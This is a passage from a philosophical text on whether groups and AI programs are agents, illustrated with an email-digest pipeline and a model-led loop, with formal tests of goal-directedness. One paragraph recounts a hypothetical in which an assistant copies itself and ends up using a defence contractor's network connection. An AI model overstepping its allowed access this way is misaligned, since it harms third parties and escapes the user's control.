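A group could meet the conditions for agency and feel nothing, so the arguments so far leave open whether any group is conscious. Materialists think that we have experiences because of how our matter is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists should probably accept that the United States also has experiences, beyond those of its people.

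Schwitzgebel starts with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while staying in contact by light signals. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and appreciate Shakespeare, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps where we would expect neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that these creatures have experiences just because their parts are separated or are themselves animals. Most materialists also accept that rabbits have experiences, so a conscious being need not be very intelligent. The remaining question is whether a country is organised in the right way to have experiences.

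The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Other people's actions shape most of what Americans see. If only one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as information passing between people, the number of connections is

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

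Transferring a lot of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download presumably isn't conscious. But the United States also uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its people, and its State Department announces its positions. Schwitzgebel doubts that the United States is less coordinated than a hamster.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, and he is not sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find criteria that exclude it, or a reason to distrust universal theories of the mind. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) answers that challenge with a principle meant to exclude groups such as countries. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the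 principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude the groups that actually exist.

### Integrated information

List agrees that the United States is a candidate for real psychological states, but argues that group agents have little or no experience. He relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not just functional, integration. Its measure of integration is Φ (phi).

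List uses a simplified definition by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Keep the present state of A fixed, set B at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes. This uncertainty, EI(B→A), measures how much A depends on B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

Φ is the value of this sum for the division whose two parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their size. In a system of two on-off switches, if each switch reverses itself at every step, its next state does not depend on the other switch, so Φ is 0. If each switch instead copies the other, randomising one makes the next state of the other completely uncertain. That gives one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2.

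The theory has some support from neuroscience. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently does not produce experience, perhaps because its parts are much less integrated. In a conscious person, a magnetic pulse to the cortex triggers widespread, complex activity. As consciousness fades, the response becomes either local or uniform.

List gives three reasons for expecting Φ to be low in a company or country:

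- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units.
- If a random process took over part of a board of directors, the remaining directors would still behave in a fairly orderly way.
- Much of the information processing takes place inside the members' heads, with less depending on the connections between them.

The theory also includes an "exclusion postulate", which resembles Putnam's rule against minds made of minds. Under this postulate, when one integrated system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. If each citizen's brain has a higher Φ than the country, the country is not conscious.

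These are estimates, since nobody can calculate Φ for a country. The point about the board is also doubtful. Directors may respond sensibly to their colleagues' votes and still act very differently depending on those votes, and Φ measures that dependence regardless of how orderly the directors are. *What it might be like to be a group agent* also finds List's rejection too quick, because groups can in principle integrate information in the required way. Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election might integrate more information than a human brain. The exclusion postulate would then have the odd consequence that one more postal ballot could make every voter lose consciousness without changing anything they said or did.

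The case for treating the United States as an agent is the same whoever is right, because it rests on how the country pursues its goals. The theory also allows consciousness without agency. Aaronson described a possible system that performs a difficult but purely mechanical calculation and has a very high Φ, but shows no sign of having goals. He takes this as evidence that integration is not sufficient for consciousness. List can accept that, since his argument requires only that integration be necessary.

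List thinks the difference between agency and experience affects what we owe to companies. In his view, an oil company can be responsible for a spill but should have only rights that serve individual people. He therefore finds the free speech rights that the US Supreme Court extended to corporations in *Citizens United* much more problematic than the right to make contracts.

### What people say about companies and robots

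In a study that List cites, Knobe and Prinz gave participants sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation. Participants accepted sentences about the company's intentions but resisted sentences about its feelings. According to Scientific American, the sentences about feelings included claims that Acme was getting depressed and that it was experiencing great joy.

The lack of a human body does not seem to explain the reluctance. On a seven-point scale, participants averaged 5.6 when asked whether a chair enchanted by a sorceress could feel happy or sad, and 1.8 when asked about Acme. However, they gave surprisingly high ratings to the sentence that Acme was "experiencing a sudden urge" to pursue internet advertising, which fits the pattern less well.

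Sytsma and Machery object that participants may have been responding to differences in behaviour or function. The enchanted chair makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly, which makes it more like a person than a company is. Sytsma and Machery also found no significant difference in how people judged "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed", although only the second mentions feeling. Other researchers, using more rigorous designs, failed to replicate Knobe and Prinz's results. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* reviews a more basic challenge, that people have no everyday concept of phenomenal consciousness. If that is right, the Acme ratings cannot show how people apply such a concept.

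Opinion about robots is divided. Bryce Huebner asked people about humans and robots that had either a human brain or a computer processor. When the question was whether a human with a processor had feelings, 11 people agreed, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For a robot with a human brain, the numbers were 9, 7 and 7. These samples are too small to show much beyond a lack of consensus. (The study of cultural differences that List mentions is also Huebner's, with Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian.)

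Rupert sets such studies aside because he wants to know which states groups really have, not how people talk about them. A realist about agency should agree that a survey cannot settle whether a company meets the three conditions. The surveys are more relevant to the liberality objection, which relies on the premise that a given thing is not an agent. Critics often support that premise by calling the alternative absurd. If most people are content to say that companies intend things, it is harder to claim that everyone finds corporate agency absurd.

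But people can find a sentence natural without taking it literally. "The bond market is nervous about inflation" sounds natural, but few people who say it think the market is an agent. A study would give better evidence on whether the three conditions match the ordinary idea of an agent if it asked people to compare companies with markets, strikers and generations, and to say which descriptions they meant literally.

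## A prompt pipeline with memory and a task

Many companies now sell software that they call "agents". Much of it depends on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which is called a prompt. A prompt pipeline sends a model a series of prompts in an order that the pipeline's author fixed in advance. If the pipeline also keeps notes and has a task, it can seem to have beliefs and a goal.

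Suppose that Ana writes a program to deal with her mail:

1. At seven each morning, her computer's scheduler starts the program, which downloads the messages that have arrived since the last run.
2. The program sends each message to a language model, with an instruction to label it urgent, routine or junk and summarise it in a sentence.
3. It adds the summaries to a notes file.
4. It sends the last two weeks of notes to the model, with an instruction to write a digest of anything Ana needs to know or do.
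5. It emails the digest to Ana and stops.

One Monday a plumber writes that he will come on Thursday at nine. The program adds a line about the visit to the notes, and the digests include a reminder for Ana until Thursday.

### The notes file

Whether the notes represent anything for the program depends on what it does with them. It isn't enough that they mean something to Ana, since a scanned letter on the same disk does too. If the program wrote the notes file and never read it, the notes would be just stored text. But it passes them to the model in step 4, so if someone changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in the file, the next digest will give Friday as the day of the plumber's visit.

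*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to credit some programs with beliefs and desires. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each character has a file of its observations in plain English. A language model rates how important these memories are, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the character's day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the best candidate for a character's belief is a sentence in this file, because the sentence plays the role of a belief when the program plans what the character will do.

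The notes in Ana's program fill this role less fully. If the plumber emails to cancel, the program adds a second line without removing the first, and the model has to work out in step 4 which is more recent. If he cancels by phone, the notes stay wrong. That alone does not disqualify them, since a company's stock records can be wrong too. But the notes depend on the emails rather than on whether the plumber is coming, and the program stops using them after two weeks regardless of what has happened.

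The model may also contain representations of its own. Critics object that language models answer inconsistently when prompts vary and merely produce statistically likely text. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate inner states might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He cites an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that encode positions in space and time consistently across different prompts. This is some evidence that models represent general features of the world. But the plumber's visit is recorded only in the file, apart from whatever the model computes while reading the notes.

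### The instruction in the prompt

The instruction to write a digest passes the test we used on the thermostat's dial. If Ana changes the instruction to "mention only bills" and the notes stay the same, the digest leaves out the plumber. The digest depends on the notes and the instruction together, so the program seems to meet List's third condition as well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count a sentence as a desire if it has the right effects. One Smallville character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party. It would be hard to explain what these conversations have in common without mentioning the party.

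Nothing comparable unites the steps of Ana's program. The instruction affects what the digest contains, but no state of the program compares Ana's situation with one in which she is up to date. The program runs at seven o'clock whether or not she is informed, so she gets a digest even if she has been up all night answering her mail. If the digest lands in her junk folder, the program does nothing about it. A thermostat, by contrast, turns the furnace off when the room is warm enough and on again when it cools.

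One could describe the goal more modestly, as producing a text that fits the instruction. Within a single step, the model can do this quite flexibly. It can summarise a long complaint, a one-line reminder or a message in Portuguese. But this flexibility ends once the model has produced its text, and the code moves to the next step whether or not the text is any good.

### Changed formats and failed tools

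Suppose Ana's mail provider changes its message format, and the code that extracts the text now returns nothing. The program sends forty blank messages to the model, stores forty useless summaries and reports to Ana that there is no news. It does the same the next day. If her password expires, the download fails and the program stops with an error message that nobody reads.

*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, suggests programmed checks between steps, which it calls gates. Ana might add a gate that stops the program when most messages are blank, and a rule that retries a failed download three times. Each addition deals with a failure she foresaw, so the program still resembles the device that works through a list of heaters.

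The pipeline therefore has little of what Pettit calls situational robustness, except within the steps the model performs. It has more internal robustness, because the digests would probably be much the same if Ana moved the notes to another disk and switched to another company's model.

### Letting the model choose the steps

Ana now rewrites the program as a model-led loop. She gives the model the goal of making sure she knows each morning about anything in her mail that needs her attention. She also gives it tools for downloading mail, editing the notes, running short scripts and sending messages. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies that the task is done.

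Anthropic's guide draws the same distinction using different terms. In a "workflow", models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an "agent", the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Willison welcomed this clarity in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about the guide. He complains mainly that the word "agent" has many definitions and that most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs.

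On the day the format changes, the loop's first download returns forty subject lines with no text. A capable model can download one raw message, find the missing text and write a script to extract it. It can also leave a note about the new format for the next day's run. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective AI Agents* likewise contrasts workflows with agents that recover from errors and persist towards a goal.

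The rewrite changes what we should say about each condition. The notes are better representations because the model can delete the plumber's visit from them when he cancels. The goal now prompts corrective action, because the model tries something else when a download fails. The model can also act on the notes and the goal together in ways Ana did not list in advance.

However, the scheduler still has to start the program at seven. List discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that we should see such systems as taking part in collaborations that humans initiate and supervise, not as acting on their own. List replies that a system might be an agent only while it is working on a task, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant.

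Ferreira thinks that much of what matters about agency is deciding whether to act at all, which he calls the "activation problem". He imagines an assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, several messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The signals alone don't determine which should come first, and the answer would change if the school messages reported an injured child. Ana's loop cannot decide to interrupt her at noon, because it is not running then. But Ferreira allows that a system that acts only when told can still be an agent. That seems right, since a night porter who does nothing until the bell rings still acts when he opens the door.

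The loop does not guarantee robustness. A poor model might request the same failed download until it reached its step limit. Anthropic also uses the term "workflow" for systems in which a central model divides a task into parts that nobody specified in advance and gives them to other models, which could be more flexible than a loop with a single tool. The developers' distinction is based on what chooses the steps, so finding out whether a system keeps to its goal takes further testing.

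### Is memory plus a task enough?

On a loose reading of the three conditions, the original pipeline is an agent. It has stored text that varies with what arrives in the mail, an instruction that sets what it should produce, and a way to act on both. But a mail-merge program, which inserts names and addresses from a list into a standard letter, would then nearly qualify too. Changing either the list or the letter changes what it sends. If the loose reading is correct, the liberality objection looks strong.

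If the criteria require robustness, having memory and a task does not make a system an agent. Its representations and goal must lead it to try something different when its first attempt fails. The loop could do this and find the missing text even if it lost its notes, whereas the pipeline could keep ten years of notes and still send Ana an empty digest after a change of format. Ferreira similarly warns against treating agency as the sum of a model, memory, tools and goals, because a system can have all of these and still fail to register the situation it is in.

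The loop qualifies as an agent on the robust reading if its model is good enough. The robust reading gives a better result than the loose one because it explains why the two programs differ even though Ana wants the same thing from both.

### The model, the program, or the program with its user

If there is an agent here, it is not obvious what it is. The language model seems the most intelligent part, but the same model may serve thousands of other programs, and by itself it has no note about the plumber and no access to Ana's mail. List, writing about free will, says the relevant agent is the whole system that the computer implements, just as it is the person who has free will, rather than the brain considered as a physical organ. On this view, the best candidate is the running program, including its notes, its tools and its use of the model.

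Ana and the program together are a weaker candidate. Ana learns about the plumber from the program and stays at home to let him in. But we can explain this by what the program recorded and what Ana wants, without attributing any further beliefs or goals to the pair, just as we can with the two people carrying a piano downstairs.

Other candidates are smaller than the program. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), David Chalmers distinguishes the model, a physical instance of it running on particular hardware, a virtual instance and a thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers it runs on. A thread is a sequence of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before, as when a service switches a user to a different model partway through. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance as the individual, even where this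 means that one conversation involves several minds. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours entities tied to conversation-based memory threads, which he calls "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

On a morning with forty messages, Ana's original pipeline calls the model forty-one times. If each call starts a new conversation, there are forty-one virtual instances. They form a thread only if passing on a few lines of notes counts as taking over a conversation. No single call sends anything, and these proposals do not settle what sends Ana's digest, since they mainly concern what we talk to.

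But on a loose reading of the three conditions, each call might count as an agent, since it processes a message, follows an instruction and produces a text. The pipeline would then be an agent containing forty-one brief ones. That is not absurd in itself, since companies are made up of people. But the people in a company have aims that help explain what they do outside their jobs, whereas treating the twenty-third call as an agent explains nothing. Requiring robustness removes most of these extra agents, because a single call cannot retry if it fails.

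Programs that create copies of themselves are harder to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine asking an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of smaller models. Months later, the police report that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear which AI was responsible, or even how many there were.

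Arbel and colleagues propose counting AI agents by their goals, so that the law can aim its penalties at whatever has the goal. They compare two pairs of twins. In one pair, Betty does not care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna will not deter Betty. In the other, each twin is equally happy whichever one succeeds, so the law should treat them as one agent and punish both.

This may be sensible for deterrence, but shared goals are not enough to make one agent under List's conditions. If Anna learns that a door is locked and Betty does not, their shared goal will not make Betty go round it. They also need a way to act on each other's information. Goals are also hard to compare. Arbel and colleagues say that an AI agent's goals depend on its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, which may conflict. Even identical instructions can set different goals,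 since "the user" in "keep the user informed" is a different person on each user's computer.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether "the AI" refers to anything unified enough to have a mental state. The paper asks what "it" refers to when there are several copies of a model, restored versions and changing hardware. If Ana restores last Monday's notes on a second computer and leaves the first running, "it" no longer refers to a single program. A functionalist can say that there are now two systems, because each has its own notes and acts on them separately. But if copies keep being added and removed, and they share some notes but not others, there may be no definite number of agents.

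### Coherence

A group of model calls is more plausibly a single agent if something prevents the calls from working against one another. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2026) argues that this matters for agency in general, and especially for realists such as List.

Suppose Ana's loop has two goals, to keep her inbox small and to keep every message she may need within easy reach. It archives the plumber's message, moves it back a few steps later, and archives it again the next morning. Each move serves one goal, but together they achieve neither. Someone who takes the intentional stance will find this behaviour hard to predict, so an account of agency based on patterns of behaviour requires some coherence from the start. A realist who looks inside the system, by contrast, may find real representations of both goals and of the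 message's location, since representations can be real without fitting together.

Shea concludes that realist accounts should add mechanisms that produce coherence. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat and to keep their friends' respect. They have to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or one action will undo what another achieved. Shea does not require perfect coherence, which people lack too. He treats the sophistication of the coherence mechanisms as one dimension of agency, alongside the sophistication of the mechanisms for pursuing goals.

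List and Pettit could reply that their standards of rationality, which require an agent's attitudes to fit one another, already cover this. But a standard only defines what counts as a failure, while Shea requires something in the system that works to prevent failures. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that groups and AI systems must satisfy certain rationality conditions "to function well", which is weaker than making coherence a condition of being an agent.

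Shea's requirement does little to exclude machines with a single goal, such as thermostats. It matters more for programs that combine many prompts, which may favor different goals. If Ana's loop replaces outdated notes and weighs a tidy inbox against easy access the same way each time, we have more reason to treat its many calls to the model as the work of one agent.

### Robust agency and other current definitions

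*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Long and co-authors, asks whether some AI systems might soon matter morally for their own sake. It sets aside the broad sense of "agent" that includes thermostats and simple programs that learn to play noughts and crosses. It is concerned with "robust agency", the ability to pursue goals through particular kinds of cognitive states and processes. (The word "robust" here does not refer to Pettit's requirement.) The report distinguishes three levels:

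- Intentional agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent what is, what ought to be and what to do.
- Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Rational agency adds the ability to assess whether they are justified and to adopt principles of conduct.

Even the first level requires slightly more than List's conditions, because it includes intentions. In Ana's pipeline, the code fixes the next step, so no separate state represents it. Her loop, by contrast, might write a plan and revise it. Long and co-authors regard programs of this kind, which combine a language model with memory and planning, as a significant step towards robust agency, but they do not claim that the systems of 2024 had it.

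Other recent definitions have different purposes. Arbel and colleagues quote an international technical standard that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. Wissuchek and Zschech want to compare products, so they look for goals, interaction with the environment, operation without direct control and learning from past interactions. They explicitly do not require mental representations. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to be able to limit a system's agency separately from its intelligence. They propose three dimensions of agency: how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how far it persists when its first approach fails.

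The definitions do not agree about Ana's programs.

| Definition | The fixed pipeline | The model-led loop |
|---|---|---|
| The international standard | Probably an agent, if a goal that Ana set counts as its own | An agent |
| Anthropic | A workflow, not an agent | An agent |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | Agentic to a low degree | More agentic, especially if it learns from its notes |
| Boddy and Joseph | Runs without supervision but gives up easily | Can persist after a failure |
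| Ferreira | Not an agent, since it does not revise what it does in the light of results | An agent if it also weighs what matters |
| Long and co-authors | Not a robust agent | A step towards robust agency |

Most of them rank the loop above the pipeline. They differ mainly in where they start using the word "agent", which matters less if one says what a system can do.

### Sceptics about artificial agents

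In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) regard most talk of AI agents as a misleading metaphor. They call systems "agentic" if they seem to pursue goals, and "agential" if they are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves. Only living things currently seem to be agential. Language models transform large arrays of numbers, and Gardner and Baulin argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics and may hide how the models work. They also point out that some broad definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

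They are right that talking about beliefs adds nothing to the mathematics. But if Ana wants to know why her digest had the wrong day, it helps to learn that Friday was written in the notes. She would not learn which line to correct from a list of every multiplication inside the model. This shows that a higher-level description can contain information that is hard to find at a lower level, though it does not prove that the note is a belief. The requirement that an agent produce and maintain itself faces the difficulties we discussed with the bacterium.

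*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. It argues that people set the systems' purposes, that the systems behave deterministically unless developers add random variation, and that manufacturers adjust them when they fail. It also holds that agency involves a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.

These points fit Ana's pipeline better than her loop. In the pipeline, the code carries out her purpose one step at a time. In the loop, the goal still comes from her, but it also guides choices she never considered. A new employee's tasks come from outside too, and a manager may correct the employee's mistakes. Consciousness and responsibility are requirements of a more demanding notion of agency than List's. The paper's claim that there is no internal representation is more relevant to his conditions, but it is hard to reconcile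 with Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that agents differ from instruments in being able to be governed by norms. Unlike a rule that forbids a particular output, a norm, such as not asserting something without adequate evidence, applies even in situations that nobody foresaw. Sarma says that an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, without trading them off against other benefits, and to stop at once when it is about to cross one. In Sarma's example, a pilot whose instruments contradict one another stops because it would be impermissible to continue, while an autopilot goes on calculating from the bad readings.

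Sarma's argument is aimed at language models trained on human preferences. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that score highly. Because that score has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety, Sarma concludes that the model can only trade them off, so it can never treat a boundary as absolute. She cites a 2023 court case in which lawyers submitted citations that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked it whether the cases were real, it said they were.

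The argument infers too much about the finished model from how it was trained. A single score may guide training, but the model need not calculate that score each time it answers. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who refuse to do certain things no matter what they stand to gain or lose. Training might likewise produce a mechanism that stops a model from doing certain things. Sarma can reply that this mechanism would only be another product of optimisation, but then it is unclear why the same is not true of the mechanism in people. Her example of the invented cases shows that a model can fail to respect a norm, as lawyers sometimes do, but not that it is unable to respect one.

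Even if Sarma is right about norms, the loop could still meet List's conditions. Her criterion also seems to exclude cats, as Pauer-Studer's did, and it would classify them as instruments, since she allows nothing between agents and instruments.

### Can List call the pipeline a tool?

Ana's pipeline seems a good example of the weaker AI systems that List would call advanced tools. But his reasons for setting such systems aside mostly concern risk. An automated train in a tunnel, for instance, can do little harm outside it, so it creates no new kind of danger. How much harm a system can do doesn't affect whether it meets his three conditions, since a driverless car confined to a test track still has its representations and goals.

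He also writes that systems above a certain "threshold of autonomy" are "new loci of agency", distinct from the people who design, own and operate them. This could mean that there is no new agent below the threshold, which would make autonomy a fourth condition. Or it could mean only that, when we assign responsibility, we should attribute the actions of a system below the threshold to its users. The second reading fits his definition better, though it implies that a tool can also be an agent.

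List's later remarks on free will suggest another defence. He considers a chess computer that evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the highest value. We can describe it as choosing among options, but also as following a fixed rule from one position to the next. He says the same about the thermostat. Since the simpler description works equally well, he thinks crediting either with free will would be over-interpretation. He is more willing to credit a system with free will when it is so complex that explaining it without reference to beliefs and goals is practically infeasible.

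A realist, however, can treat this only as a rule about evidence, because Ana's pipeline would not become an agent if she lost the source code and could no longer explain its behavior in simpler terms.

A better reason for List to call the pipeline a tool is that it barely meets his second condition. Its instruction shapes the digest, but nothing in the program makes it act when Ana remains uninformed. List can give this reason if he reads the condition as requiring a state that responds to success and failure. He then has to read it the same way for companies, and accept that a sufficiently capable version of the loop is an agent even though Ana also uses it as a tool.

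## Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

So far, we have had to rely on intuition to decide how flexible a system must be to count as pursuing a goal. Computer scientists have proposed formal tests that could set the threshold before anyone looks at the disputed cases.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a "device", some rule links its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an "agent", it has a goal and mostly does whatever best achieves it. When the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

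P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one for each balloon, and allows for mistakes. The device hypothesis covers about 10¹⁴ rules that choose the next move from the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. Its prior probability is divided among so many rules that one happening to fit gives it less support.

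In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. That path had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the triangle was an agent and 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ if it was a device, so

P(agent | path) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ / (1.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.3 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.999

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured the device hypothesis by a factor of hundreds of millions. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another was classified as an agent only when the agent hypothesis allowed its goal to change.

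This is close to Bennett's view that we should prefer a mechanical explanation if it covers the same behaviour. A simple rule predicts the path of a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall much better than any of the four goals does, even though one could say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. Bennett left open how many adjustable parameters a single rule may have. The calculation sets no fixed limit, but each extra parameter makes the device hypothesis less specific and so lowers its probability.

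The result still depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. If the observer had included the goal of visiting four corners in order, a circling triangle might have looked more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The test would therefore give it a roughly one-half probability of pursuing a goal. This matches many people's hesitation, but it is a strange result for a realist. We know exactly how a thermostat works, so our uncertainty can't be about what is inside it.

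The test also measures only behaviour. The body steered from Mars would pass, and so would the robot controlled by a table of camera images, at least if the observer did not already have the table. For a realist, a high probability is therefore only a reason to examine how the system works internally.

### Changing what a system's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The paper objects that a test based only on actual behaviour could mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for an agent trying to stop the water. Under the paper's proposal, the rock is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe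 were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

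If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter lowers q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start choosing left. It should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

Experiments like this can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

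To apply the test to a thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program usually can't adapt.

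A critic of the three conditions may welcome the test's result for the thermostat, but the test is much more demanding than List's definition. The kitchen robot would fail it if someone reversed its motors and it kept driving away from the spoon. E. coli would fail if its motors responded the wrong way round, though the bacterium together with natural selection might pass. Many insects might fail too, if they inherit their routines and cannot revise them. All of these would pass if the system included the process that created them, but so would the thermostat, and that result is unsurprising because nobody doubted that the thermostat's designers were agents.

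A language model can pass without retraining if it learns about the change from the text it receives. If someone told the model in Ana's loop that its delete command now archives messages, a capable model would look for another way to delete them.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency" to make clear that it does not involve felt experience. The paper agrees with List on this point.

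### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The tests described so far sort systems into agents and everything else, or give the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better we can predict a system's actions if we suppose that it has a certain goal. For a single decision between n options, their score is

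MEG = E[log P(action | goal) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", and E means the average over what the system actually does. P(action | goal) is the probability given to an action by a model that pursues the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The model's competence is set to the level that best fits the behaviour. log(1/n) is the log probability we would get by guessing.

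Suppose that a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident.

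MacDermott and colleagues' definition is easy to apply to a thermostat, although they don't use that example. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm each time the thermostat acts, and the goal is to bring the temperature closer to the setting. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If a faulty switch makes it right only 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19.

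The thermostat does so well because the score compares predictions based on its goal with guessing. Someone who knew the rule "on when cold, off when warm" could predict its behavior perfectly without mentioning a goal, but the score doesn't account for this. Orseau and colleagues do compare the goal with such a rule, which is why the thermostat is a borderline case for them. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because it can't revise its rule. The mathematics doesn't help decide which of these tests matters for agency.

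A system can have a goal and still get a low score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had a program find the best route across a grid to a target while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the program's score for reaching it fell, although its route was still the best possible. More routes now led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the program was pursuing it.

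The score also depends on what we assume the goal is about. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score. A thermostat stuck on would be perfectly directed at being on, much as Dennett's lectern supposedly wants to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition and also argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It holds that looking for goals among a model's internal states does not avoid the problem, since one still has to say what would count as a goal.

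### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter records where the mouse goes but leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. They also consider a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good each action would be. The method finds two agents in a detailed model of this program but one in a coarser model.

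Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They divide the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties, and claim that we can't say whether a system has any of them without first making a choice that the system does not settle for us:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
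- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a system counts as the source depends on which causes we include in our model.
- **A goal.** We need some principle for excluding trivial goals. Otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
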